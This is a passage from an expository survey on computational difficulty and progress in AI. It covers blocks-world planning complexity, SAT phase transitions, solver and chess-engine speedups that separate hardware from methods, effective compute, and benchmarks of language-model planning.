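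The difficulty comes from what Gupta and Nau called deadlocks. Suppose A is on C and B is on D, and the goal is to have A on D and B on C. Neither A nor B can go straight to its final place, because the other is in the way. One of them has to go on the table first, which adds a move. With a single deadlock, it doesn't matter which block goes on the table, but when many deadlocks overlap, moving one block may resolve several at once.

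The move that resolves the most deadlocks can be the wrong one. In one of Gupta and Nau's examples, putting a certain block on the table resolves three deadlocks, while each alternative resolves two. But three other blocks have to go to the table anyway, and moving them resolves all the deadlocks. Every plan that starts with the first block takes at least 16 moves, while the shortest plan takes 15.

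To prove that no clever rule is likely to avoid this trouble, Gupta and Nau used a problem from Karp's list. It starts with a set of points joined by arrows and asks for the smallest number of arrows to remove so that no closed loop is left. They turned any such drawing into a blocks problem as follows:

1. Build a tower for each point, with "out" blocks in its upper part and "in" blocks in its lower part.
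2. For an arrow from point 1 to point 2, require that an out block from tower 1 end up on an in block from tower 2. Send all the remaining blocks to the table.
3. If another arrow runs back from 2 to 1, each of the two out blocks sits above the place where the other must go. They are deadlocked. Longer loops cause deadlocks in the same way.
4. Putting one of these out blocks on the table costs one extra move and ends the deadlock, just as removing its arrow breaks the loop.

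The shortest plan therefore has one move for each misplaced block and one more for each arrow that must be removed. Two points joined by an arrow in each direction give 14 blocks, 12 of them misplaced, and a shortest plan of 13 moves. A fast method for finding shortest plans would find the fewest arrows to remove, and so would give a fast way to solve every problem in NP.

Planning researchers had used the blocks world mainly to study a different difficulty, in which a program has to undo one goal to achieve another. In their standard example, Sussman's anomaly, C is on A, B is on the table, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. A program that first puts A on B has to undo this to get B onto C. If it first puts B on C, it has to undo that to free A. But the example contains no deadlock, and Gupta and Nau's method solves it in three moves by moving C to the table, B onto C, and A onto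 B. The method makes any move that puts a block in its final place, and puts a block on the table temporarily only when no such move exists.

Their results also hold with pyramids and blocks of different sizes, as on SHRDLU's table, if no object may rest on a smaller one. Limiting the room on the table changes the methods but not the basic result. Combining different sizes with limited room makes the problem much harder, because it then includes the Towers of Hanoi, in which a player moves a tower of discs between three places without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *p* discs takes 2ᵖ − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 discs, so no method can carry it out quickly, whether or not P equals NP.

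### Large problems with known structure

In practice, the simplest version of the blocks world is much easier than the NP-hardness proof might suggest. Slaney and Thiébaux, in *Blocks World*, list a 1995 report, "Ten Thousand Blocks in Under a Second", about methods that quickly find nearly shortest plans. They also wrote a program that finds the shortest plan and handles up to about 150 blocks fairly well. There are more than 10²⁶² ways to arrange 150 blocks, so the program clearly does not check them all.

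Even dismantling every tower and rebuilding usually works well. *Planning by Rewriting* (2011) cites experiments by Slaney and Thiébaux in which this method's plans were about 1.22 times the shortest length over the range of sizes considered. They conjectured that with enough blocks it might be as good on average as the best possible method. That is plausible because in a large random problem almost every block is misplaced, and few can go straight to their final positions.

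By contrast, IPP, a general planning program that *Planning by Rewriting* used for comparison, could not solve problems with more than 20 blocks within 1,000 seconds of computer time. The comparison is not quite fair, because IPP looked for plans with as few time steps as possible, but the gap between 20 blocks and 10,000 is too large for that alone to explain. The people who wrote the faster programs knew that the table is always a safe place to put a block, while a general planner has to derive this or work without it.

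A huge number of arrangements is therefore not enough to make a problem hard. In stacking blocks, the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill stressed occurs when a program searches the arrangements blindly, but a programmer who understands the problem's structure can avoid it. Early planners' trouble with stacking blocks is not evidence for the difficulty account, except where they had to find the shortest plan.

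The delay is better evidence for the repetition account. The blocks world had been the most common planning example since the 1960s, and Slaney and Thiébaux found it surprising that researchers had only recently studied it in depth. *Blocks World Revisited* (2001) argues that toy domains got a bad name partly because researchers understood them superficially and so designed poor experiments. The proof that the simple rule never needs more than twice the fewest possible moves takes a few lines, and someone could have written it down in 1971. However, the builders of early planners used blocks only to test general methods, so a rule that works only for blocks would not have helped them.

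### The cost of generality

A general planner must accept any set of actions. In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, Bylander (1994) studied how hard this makes planning when states and actions are described by lists of statements, as in STRIPS. He proved that deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and the PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in it. Specialists believe they are harder than any problem in NP, but nobody has proved even that they lie outside P.

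Bylander's proof resembles Cook's. Statements can record what is in each cell of a computer's memory, and an action can carry out one step of its program. A planner that could always decide quickly whether a goal is reachable could therefore decide quickly whether any such program reaches its "accept" state.

Such plans can be extremely long. With 20 statements there are about a million possible states, and the shortest plan may pass through many of them. The planner can save memory by guessing a state halfway through the plan, then checking each half separately by splitting it the same way. This takes only about 20 levels of halving, so the planner never has to hold more than a few dozen states. But it may have to try every possible halfway state at every level, which can take an enormous amount of time.

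Simplifying the actions helps surprisingly little. The problem remains PSPACE-complete even if each action depends on only two statements being true and changes only two. It becomes polynomial if each action changes one statement and depends only on statements being true, and a slightly modified blocks world falls into this class. A planner can then aim for an intermediate state, such as having every block on the table, and continue from there. Bylander found only one polynomial class that seemed easy for means-ends analysis, the method of GPS and STRIPS. Actions in that class have no preconditions, which rules out even the requirement that a block's top be clear before the block is moved.

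He considered these results discouraging for planners meant to work on any subject. They give a mathematical reason for Lighthill's observation that general problem-solvers disappointed while programs full of specific knowledge did well. If P and PSPACE differ, no planner can be fast on every problem, so a fast one has to exploit features of the problems it is given. *Time and Space Bounds for Planning* shows that, under stronger assumptions than P ≠ NP, many classes of planning problems either have a polynomial method or require exponential time.

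But the proofs cannot explain why machines fell behind people, because the same limits apply to a person planning a day's errands. Bylander argued that theories that require intractable computations cannot explain intelligence, because no intelligent creature has time for them. People must therefore solve easier special cases or settle for plans that are good enough, and the proofs do not prevent a program from doing the same.

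### Where the hard cases are

Hard cases may also be rare, or occur mainly under particular conditions. Researchers have studied this most thoroughly for satisfiability, the problem of assigning true or false to each letter in a formula so that the whole formula is true. In 1992 David Mitchell, Bart Selman and Hector Levesque generated random formulas with many clauses, each containing three letters, any of which could be negated, as in "P or not-Q or R". A solution had to satisfy every clause.

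The number of clauses per letter made an enormous difference. A clause fails for only one of the eight ways of choosing its three values, so a random choice satisfies it with probability 7/8. With *n* letters and *m* clauses, the average number of solutions is 2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ. For 100 letters, this gives the following averages:

| Clauses | Clauses per letter | Average number of solutions | Typical search |
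|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | about 3 × 10¹⁸ | Short, because solutions are everywhere |
| 430 | 4.3 | about 150,000 | Long |
| 800 | 8 | about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ | Shorter, because contradictions appear early |

The middle average is misleading because a few formulas with a great many solutions pull it up. At about 4.3 clauses per letter, roughly half the formulas have no solution. Mitchell and his colleagues found the hardest cases at this ratio. A program can set many letters before it discovers that its first choices were wrong. Some earlier researchers had concluded from random tests that satisfiability was usually easy, but they had drawn their formulas from the easy ranges.

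Formulas described as easy are easy only relative to others. In 1988 Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved that if the number of clauses per letter is fixed and high enough, then for almost all random formulas the shortest refutation by a standard method called resolution grows exponentially with the number of letters. Real problems, however, are rarely random. Programs can often settle million-letter formulas from computer chip design, while random formulas with a few thousand letters can be too hard for them. This is partly because the programs have improved over decades. So even the typical difficulty of an NP-hard problem depends on where the cases come from, and anyone who blames a program's failure on difficulty needs to show that its cases were hard.

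### Claims of difficulty without proof

Complexity theory applies only to problems whose cases and correct answers are precisely defined. Many of the tasks on which early AI gave disappointing results lack such a definition, and common sense is the best-known example. Nobody can prove a lower bound on the computation needed to understand why Janet offers a lollipop for a ball until someone defines what it means to understand the story.

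Researchers have formalised parts of common-sense reasoning, such as concluding that a bird can fly unless there is a reason to think otherwise. In 1992 Georg Gottlob proved that an important version of this reasoning is, on standard assumptions, harder than the problems in NP. But people draw such conclusions at once, so Bylander's argument applies too. The proof shows that the formal version is hard in the worst case, but that version may not describe well what people do.

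The Cyc project provides some evidence from experience. Lenat began it in 1984 to enter everyday knowledge by hand, and in 1995 he reported that it held about a million statements, more than Minsky and Papert had guessed would be needed for general common sense. Cyc still lacked general common sense, which counts against their guess, although the statements may have been the wrong ones or the program may have used them badly. Cyc also shows only that one approach was laborious, and language models did not need that approach.

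Some AI researchers call problems such as full language understanding "AI-complete", meaning that a program could solve them only if it could do everything else that takes human intelligence. The term is modelled on "NP-complete", but people usually use it without the mathematics. Karp could say that either all his problems have efficient algorithms or none do, because he had reductions linking them. Nobody has shown how to reduce tidying a kitchen to translating a sentence. In 2007 Dafna Shahaf and Eyal Amir proposed a formal definition in which a computer may consult a person, and a problem's difficulty depends partly on how much the person has to do. This makes the term more precise, but it measures difficulty relative to what people already do well.

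Machine translation was a standard example of an AI-complete problem, but by 2017 neural networks could translate ordinary text usefully without being able to do much else. Useful translation therefore did not require general intelligence, though a defender of the term can answer that only perfect translation was supposed to. The later success of single networks at translation, algebra and proofs suggests that these tasks have a lot in common, but it does not prove that solving any one of them requires solving the others.

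In 1988, Moravec made a different claim about difficulty. He observed that it was easier for computers to match adults at checkers or intelligence tests than to match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. He attributed this to evolution, which had improved perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. People find seeing easy because they do not notice the work their brains are doing.

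Computers did not become good at tasks in the order that proofs of difficulty would suggest. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved, without any assumption about P and NP, that deciding who wins at chess takes exponential time when the game is generalised to boards of any size. No comparable theorem exists for recognising a cup. Yet Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, fifteen years before neural networks made their breakthrough in recognising objects. The theorem applies to perfect play on ever larger boards, while Deep Blue only had to play better than the champion on an ordinary board. Programmers also knew the rules of chess, but could not write down rules for what a cup looks like.

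Moravec's observation is therefore mainly about which programs people could write, and learning from examples has changed that. The observation also rests on selected examples. People remember tasks that are easy for a child and hard for a computer, or the reverse, because they are surprising. They have less reason to mention tasks that are hard for both, such as forecasting an earthquake, or easy for both, such as telling a high note from a low one. To test the claim, researchers would need to choose a broad sample of tasks in advance and compare how much computation, data and human effort a program needs to match people on each.

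## Measurements that separate faster machines from better methods

Programs can now solve satisfiability problems with a million variables, but both programs and computers have improved over the decades. The cleanest way to separate the two effects is to run old and new programs on both old and new computers and compare the four results.

### Satisfiability solvers twenty years apart

*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compared three solvers released between 1996 and 2003 with three released between 2016 and 2019. All six ran on both a 467 MHz Pentium III from 1999 and a server bought in 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems.

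| Average share of problems solved | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 26.3% | 40.0% |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 46.8% | 95.5% |

The new computer alone added about 14 percentage points and the new solvers alone added about 21, but using both together added 69. About half of the improvement therefore appeared only when new solvers ran on a new computer.

This can happen even if the speed gains from machines and methods simply multiply. Suppose a problem takes 100 hours with an old solver on an old computer, and that the new solver and the new computer are each 20 times faster. Either one alone cuts the time to five hours, which still counts as a failure under a 15-minute limit. Together they cut it to 15 minutes. But new solvers may also depend on new hardware. MapleSat, the winner of a 2019 contest, solved 195 problems on the new computer and only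 77 on the old one. Fichte and colleagues suspected that its developers had tuned it for modern machines.

The main change in method came in the late 1990s, when solvers began to learn from each contradiction. Until then, most used a procedure that Martin Davis, George Logemann and Donald Loveland had published in 1962. It sets one letter at a time to true or false, works out the consequences, and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. Suppose a solver has set A, B, C and D to true, and the contradiction depends only on A and D. A solver that only backs up may set A and D to true again for every combination of B and C. A learning solver adds the clause "not-A or not-D", which rules out that pair from then on. The solvers of 2019 still had the 1962 procedure at their core, so this progress was cumulative.

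The computer scientist Donald Knuth had written solvers of both kinds in a uniform style, without special hardware tricks. His plain backtracking solver solved six of the 200 problems on the 1999 computer and four on the 2019 one, while his learning solver went from 31 to 98. Twenty years of faster hardware did not help plain backtracking, as Lighthill's argument about the combinatorial explosion would predict. But when a separate program simplified the formulas first, the backtracking solver went from four problems to 45, so even an old search method can benefit from speed once the formulas are simplified.

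The comparison probably favours the new solvers somewhat, because the problems came from contests held in 2009 and 2012, and developers had often used this collection to tune their programs. The result also depends on the scoring method. If a problem counts as solved when any of a group's three solvers solves it, the old solvers on the new computer and the new solvers on the old computer both solve 124 problems.

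### Linear and integer programming

Linear programming means choosing quantities to make a total as large or small as possible within given limits. A classic example is finding the cheapest diet that meets a list of nutritional requirements. In a mixed-integer program, some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of ships to send, which makes the problem NP-hard.

Bixby (2012), in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, reports that after George Dantzig published his simplex method in the late 1940s, solving a diet problem with 77 variables by hand took 120 person-days. Between 1988 and 2004, better methods made CPLEX, a leading program for solving such linear programs, about 3,300 times faster, while computers became about 1,600 times faster. Together they made it more than five million times faster. By the mid-1980s, many people had thought that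 this kind of software was mature and would improve only as computers did.

Bixby ran twelve versions of the commercial solver CPLEX on identical machines, using 1,892 mixed-integer programs from industry and research. Multiplying the speedups from one version to the next gave a factor of more than 29,000. The largest single speedup, more than tenfold, came in 1998. Mathematicians had published relevant theory for about thirty years, but commercial programs had used almost none of it until CPLEX's developers went through it systematically and added as many of the ideas as they could. Someone who looked only at commercial software would have concluded that the methods had stagnated since the 1970s, even though the theory had been accumulating.

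*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) points out that Bixby had an incentive to show a lot of progress because he ran Gurobi, a company that sells such software. But it adds that his time limit made old versions look faster than they were. Bixby stopped each run after 30,000 seconds, or a little over eight hours, so an old version that needed a month was recorded as needing only that long.

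Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, compared the best solvers from around 2001 with the best of 2020. To measure the effect of hardware separately, they ran the old code on both a Pentium III and a modern computer.

| Source of the gain, about 2001 to 2020 | Linear programs | Mixed-integer programs |
|---|---|---|
| Faster computers | about 20-fold | about 20-fold |
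| Better methods | about 9-fold | about 50-fold |
| Both | about 180-fold | about 1,000-fold |

The gain for linear programs is far smaller than Bixby's 3,300-fold, but the two measurements cover periods that barely overlap. Bixby wrote that the standard methods had hardly improved since 2004, so progress in methods can stop for years and then start again.

The averages also leave out the largest gains, because Koch and colleagues could calculate a speed-up only for problems that both generations could solve. In the newest collection, the old solvers could not solve 149 of the 240 mixed-integer problems within a day, even on a modern computer. The new solvers typically took less than two minutes. If each failure counts as the full time limit, the average speed-up on this collection is 37 with a limit of one hour and 335 with a limit of 24 hours. If each failure counts as ten times the 24-hour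 limit, the average rises to 1,647. Because the average depends so heavily on the time limit and the penalty for failures, Koch and colleagues reported the 50-fold speed-up and the newly solvable problems separately.

Faster machines would not have helped the old solvers much. Only 14 problems took them between two and 24 hours, so on a machine twelve times faster they would have solved few more problems within two hours. According to Koch and colleagues, better methods almost always produce the first solution to a problem. Methods and hardware then both shorten the solving time until the problem is easy, and after that most gains come from hardware.

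This field fits the idea of cumulative progress well. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) attributes the gains to decades of small improvements in many components, not to any single technique. Other fields have improved less evenly. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) notes that some areas stagnated while others improved rapidly. In 2013 Katja Grace reviewed six areas of computing and found that gains from better methods were roughly 50% to 100% as large as those from hardware.

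### Search speed and playing strength in chess

Chess is useful for this question because players have ratings. On the Elo scale, a player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76%, counting a draw as half a win. A lead of 400 points raises this to about 91%.

Progress in search came partly from better methods. With 35 legal moves in each position, a program that looks six single moves ahead faces about 1.8 billion lines of play. Alpha-beta pruning avoids most of them by skipping the remaining replies to a move once one reply refutes it. In the best case, this cuts the number of lines to about 86,000 and still finds the same best move.

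In his 1974 review, McCarthy mentioned that he would lose a £250 bet if chess programs did not get beyond the level of an experienced amateur by 1978. He had bet against David Levy, a Scottish international master, who wagered in 1968 that no computer would beat him within ten years. *Chess and Informatics*, a set of lecture slides, records that Levy won the deciding match in 1978 but lost one game, the first a computer had won against a master. In 1981 Cray Blitz became the first program to earn a master-level rating. Deep Thought beat Bent Larsen, a former contender for the world championship, in 1988, and Deep Blue beat the champion Garry Kasparov 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997.

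Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, put the ratings of the best chess programs at about 800 in 1956 and over 2700 in 1997. Over the same period, the number of move sequences they could explore grew ten-million-fold, or about 23 doublings. Ratings therefore rose by about 82 points per doubling. Chess programmers' usual rule of thumb is 70 points per doubling, so more search could explain most of the rise. But Moravec also credited a few good ideas found by trial and error, stored openings and endings, and better scoring of positions.

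Deep Blue had 480 chips designed for chess. It examined 200 million positions a second, according to Coding Horror's *Thanks For Ruining Another Game Forever, Computers*. Moravec estimated that a general-purpose computer would need 3 million MIPS to do the chips' work, while Deep Blue's ordinary processors supplied about 1,000.

The programs that reached master level in the early 1980s relied mainly on fast, deep search, so McCarthy was wrong to expect that they would need more than better tree search. He was partly right that knowledge of patterns helps. Deep Blue's developers reported that its chips could recognise about 8,000 patterns when scoring a position. But people had chosen these patterns, and the machine did not form the kind of abstract plans McCarthy had described.

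Later programs give his view more support. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and beat Stockfish, then one of the strongest programs. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined about 70 million. A neural network trained to recognise promising positions made up for the difference. AlphaZero did not use less computation overall, because its large network needed far more arithmetic to evaluate each position. It still searched a tree, so learned patterns improved the search but did not replace it.

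McCarthy was more certain about Go, which he thought would require a program to divide the game into subproblems and combine the results. AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, beat a leading professional in 2016 without a separate mechanism for this, though its networks may have learned something similar.

### A modern chess program on an old computer

Michael Hippke estimated how well a modern chess program would have played on the computers of the 1990s. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, a forum post from 2020, he limited the number of positions that Stockfish 8, a program from 2016, could examine. He refined the test a year later in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, repeatedly halving the number of positions to measure how much each halving weakened play.

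| Positions examined per move | Rating | Points lost in the last halving |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 | – |
| 8.7 million | 3288 | 14 |
| 1.1 million | 3205 | 35 |
| 137,000 | 2977 | 53 |
| 68,000 | 2802 | 175 |
| 8,500 | 2238 | 201 |
| 4,300 | 1903 | 335 |

The individual figures are somewhat erratic, but extra search clearly helps less as the program gets stronger, so the rule of 70 points per doubling is only a rough average.

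Hippke concluded that Stockfish 8 would have matched Kasparov, who was rated about 2850, on an ordinary home computer of 1997. Home computers running the programs of their own day did not reach that level until about 2006. Stockfish 8 was measured at about 127,000 positions a second on a 500 MHz home computer from 1999. Deep Blue examined about 1,600 times as many, which suggests how much methods have improved.

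The exact date is less certain, because Hippke first estimated 1994 and the result depends on how much time the program has for each move. A 75 MHz computer from 1995 ran Stockfish at 6,200 positions a second. In three minutes, it would examine about 1.1 million positions, which gives a rating of 3205 in the table. But ratings based on games between programs may not be comparable with human ratings, and Hippke simulated the slow machines on a fast one with more memory than many of them had.

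He also tried the reverse experiment. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* describes matches between Stockfish 3, from 2013, and Stockfish 13, from 2021. The old version needed about 32 times as much computation to play as well as the new one. Good home computers became about eight times faster over the same period, and that speedup raised the old version's rating by 189 points. This is half of the 379-point gap between the versions on an independent rating list, but only 30% of the 631-point gap that the Stockfish team measured by playing its own versions against each other. Measured in doublings of computation, faster hardware accounts for three and the better program for five, so hardware's share is 38%. All these figures come from the same two programs in very fast games.

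The share of progress due to faster hardware also depends on the length of the period. Rebel 6, a strong chess program of the mid-1990s, was rated 2415 on a computer of its time. On a modern computer, it lost all of its first 1,000 games against Stockfish. In a longer match it drew 18 of 1,911 games, which suggested a rating of about 2689. About 200 times as much computing power therefore raised its rating by only 274 points, or 23% of the gap between the two programs when each ran on a computer of its own period.

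### Convolutional networks from 1989 to 2012

Neural networks for recognising pictures are the best-known case of an old method that succeeded once researchers had more data and computing power. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Laboratories trained a convolutional network to read handwritten digits from US postal codes. Such a network applies the same small filters at every position in the picture. The 1989 network's first layer had 768 units, each connected to a patch of 5 by 5 pixels. Because units shared weights, the layer needed only 300 instead of 19,200, one for each connection, and the network could learn from a few thousand examples.

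In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the ImageNet contest with a much larger convolutional network, AlexNet.

| | Bell Laboratories, 1989 | AlexNet, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Ten digits | 1,000 kinds of object |
| Training pictures | 7,291 | About 1.2 million |
| Picture size | 16 × 16 points, grey | 224 × 224 points, colour |
| Adjustable values | About 10,000 | About 60 million |
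| Training time | Three days on a workstation | Five to six days on two graphics processors |
| Test error | 5% | 15.3%, with five guesses per picture |

The runner-up to AlexNet in 2012 had an error of 26.2%. Training AlexNet took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. A 1989 workstation, running at about a million operations a second, would have needed about 16,000 years to do the same training. Nobody in 1989 could have met McCarthy's challenge to run such a program slowly, so the computing-power account is right that speed was an obstacle.

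But AlexNet also differed from the 1989 network in method. The old network's units squashed their outputs between fixed limits, which weakens the signals a network learns from as they pass through many layers. AlexNet's units replaced negative values with zero and left positive values unchanged. In a test on a smaller network, this made training about six times faster. Krizhevsky and colleagues also switched off randomly chosen units during training, so that the network could not rely too heavily on any one of them. They also trained the network on shifted and mirrored copies of the pictures. Both techniques reduced its tendency to memorise the training set.

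In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the 1989 network and trained it on similar digits. Training took about 90 seconds on his laptop, nearly 3,000 times faster than the original three days, and the error rate was about 4%. He then added modern training techniques while keeping the same data and about the same network size, and the number of errors fell by about 60%. Some of these techniques needed more passes through the data, which would have taken a long time on 1989 computers.

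Karpathy's experiment shows that a faster machine alone mostly produces the same mediocre result sooner. Speed mattered because it let researchers train much larger networks. They also needed labelled photographs, and ImageNet's creators only began publishing their collection in 2009. More data is neither a faster machine nor a better method, so dividing the credit between those two either leaves data out or miscounts it as one of them.

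### Effective compute

Researchers who study large neural networks often combine hardware and methods into one number, called effective compute. It is the physical computation used to train a system multiplied by the efficiency of its method relative to an earlier method. Suppose a laboratory trains one system with 10²⁰ operations and a later one with 10²², using a new method that needs only an eighth as many operations to reach the same result. Physical computation has grown 100-fold and efficiency eightfold, so effective compute has grown 800-fold. The old method would have needed 8 × 10²² operations to match the new system.

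Researchers can count the operations but usually cannot observe efficiency directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the usual solution to how economists measure productivity, as the growth in output that more labour and capital do not explain. If *C* is a measure of capability, *T* is training computation and *A* is the quality of the methods, the standard model is

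*C* = *A* × *T*

Researchers measure *C* and *T* and calculate *A* as whatever is left. Anything they have not measured, such as better training data, therefore counts as an improvement in method.

In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown at OpenAI measured progress in image-recognition methods more directly, by training later networks until they were as accurate as AlexNet. By 2019 the best of these needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* points out that such measurements can begin only after somebody has demonstrated the capability. They leave out the ideas that made AlexNet possible, just as a speed-up cannot include problems that the old solvers never finished. In 2022 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated a halving time of nine months from a statistical model of many image-recognition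 results, with a plausible range of four to 25 months.

Anson Ho and colleagues did the same for language models in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They analysed more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on how well models predicted the next word in standard texts. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, with a range of five to 14 months. Over the whole period, better methods multiplied effective compute by more than 10,000, and growth in physical computation multiplied it by about 10 million. On these figures, better methods account for roughly a third of the growth, counted in factors of ten.

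### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), tried to find the individual improvements behind this estimated gain of about 22,000-fold over the period. They trained small models with and without important innovations and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations described in the literature added less than another factor of ten, bringing the explained total to less than 100-fold.

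The largest missing part of the gain depended on the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers, the attention-based networks that most language models use, with LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes text one word at a time. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation. When they extrapolated this trend to the largest models and added the other innovations, they could explain a gain of about 6,930-fold, most of it from the change to transformers. This is much closer to 22,000, but it assumes that the trend from small experiments holds for models far larger than the ones they trained.

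Chess shows a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Hippke found that Leela Chess Zero, a program built around a neural network, needed about twice as much computation as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3000 on a slow computer. But neural-network programs could beat conventional ones when run on fast graphics processors.

If a method's advantage depends on scale, no single number can measure it. Gundlach and colleagues found that the estimated rate of progress depends strongly on which older method is the reference. They also concluded that new methods have helped developers with large computers more than those with small ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers an extreme case, in which better methods raise capability only until the available computation becomes the limit. In that case, even a sudden leap in methods would bring limited gains until somebody built more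 computers.

The estimates also differ because researchers measure different things. Predicting the next word is a narrow test, and most published benchmarks become too easy within a few years. To address this, Ho and another group of colleagues gave every model a level of capability and every benchmark a level of difficulty in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and assumed that a model's score depends on the gap between the two. This let them compare two models that never took the same test through other models that shared tests with each, much as chess ratings compare players who have never played each other. They estimated faster gains in efficiency than most earlier work did, though their results were broadly consistent with it.

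The higher estimate is probably due partly to benchmark scores also reflecting training done after a model has learned to predict text, such as practice in solving problems. Some small models look very efficient because they learned from a larger model's answers, and their totals leave out the computation used to train the larger model. Developers may also tune their models to well-known benchmarks, as the makers of optimisation software did.

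Better measurements would reduce these disagreements, but they could not produce a unique share for hardware and another for methods. Suppose a new method with *T* units of computation performs as well as the old one with *T* to the power 1.2. The new method is then worth a tenfold increase in computation at 10⁵ units and a thousandfold increase at 10¹⁵. Moving from the old method with 10⁵ units to the new one with 10¹⁵ improves performance as much as keeping the old method and increasing computation by 13 factors of ten. The new method accounts for one of those factors if its contribution is measured at 10⁵ units, but three if it is measured at 10¹⁵.

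| Order of the two changes | Credit to computation | Credit to the method |
|---|---|---|
| More computation, then the new method | 10 factors of ten | 3 factors of ten |
| The new method, then more computation | 12 factors of ten | 1 factor of ten |

The method therefore gets either 23% or 8% of the credit, depending only on which change is counted first. Averaging the two percentages gives a single figure, but this is only a convention for sharing credit, since the laboratory needed both changes to get the full gain.

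## Tests of present systems on old puzzles, new benchmarks and real work

Language models may still show the early pattern of succeeding on small cases and failing on larger ones, whether they owe more to faster machines or to better methods. Researchers have tested for this pattern, sometimes with the same puzzles used in early AI work.

### The blocks world again

Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University created a set of planning tests for language models, described in *PlanBench* (2022). The part they have used most has 600 blocks-world problems, each with three to five blocks and a shortest solution of two to 16 steps. These problems are small even compared with SHRDLU's table. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) called them "somewhat simple", because most need no more than eight steps.

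PlanBench also has a disguised version of the same problems, which replaces the usual names with unrelated words but keeps the logic. A conventional planner in the tradition of STRIPS does equally well on both versions because it doesn't use the names' meanings. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, compared one such planner with language models that had to write out the plans themselves.

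| System | Ordinary names | Disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 35% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 62.6% | 0.8% |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 52.8% |
| Fast Downward, a conventional planner | 100% | 100% |

GPT-4 evidently depended on familiar wording. Even when the prompt explained how to translate the disguised words back, its score rose only to 10%. OpenAI's o1-preview, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, did far better. But it solved only 23.6% of 110 larger problems, which had six to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 steps, and those it solved were mostly the shorter ones. Of 100 problems with no solution, it correctly identified 27 as unsolvable and gave a complete plan for 54.

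The old pattern of solving only small versions of a problem still held in September 2024. Moving every block to the table and rebuilding from the bottom solves a block-stacking problem of any size, so a system that had mastered this rule should not have failed at 20 blocks.

By 2026 the results looked very different. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new tasks to reduce the chance that a model had seen them in training. They covered eight kinds of problem, with 45 tasks for each, and the blocks-world tasks had five to 477 blocks. Each model had one attempt per task and no tools, while the conventional planners had 30 minutes. A separate program checked every plan the models produced.

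| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA, a conventional planner | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a 2023 competition winner | 234 | 234 |

In the blocks world, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of the 45 tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 29. Gemini models often moved every block to the table first. They may have learned this method from published descriptions, but they still had to carry it out without a mistake, and some valid plans in the study ran to more than 200 steps.

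Gemini's written reasoning showed that, even with the names disguised, it regularly recognised four of the eight kinds of problem from their structure, including the blocks world. But recognition does not seem to explain its score. Disguising the names cut the number of tasks it solved by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 on the four kinds it recognised and from 141 to 134 on the four it never recognised.

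Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, so their results do not cover the NP-hard problem of finding the shortest one, where conventional planners remain far ahead. The planners used a single processor core and often finished within seconds, while the language models needed large clusters of graphics processors. Gemini also did worse than LAMA at coordinating planetary rovers, solving 16 tasks to LAMA's 34.

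Models of about the same age can also differ widely. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97% without help on four PlanBench sets, including the disguised blocks world. GPT-5.4 did much worse on its own, but it scored 100% on three of the sets and over 90% on the fourth when it was used with a procedure that expressed each problem in a formal planning language.

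### Towers and river crossings

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, attracted wide press coverage in June 2025 because it seemed to show that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length as o1-preview does, fail on larger puzzles. The study tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on four puzzles that could be enlarged step by step. The models had no tools and could use up to 64,000 tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write.

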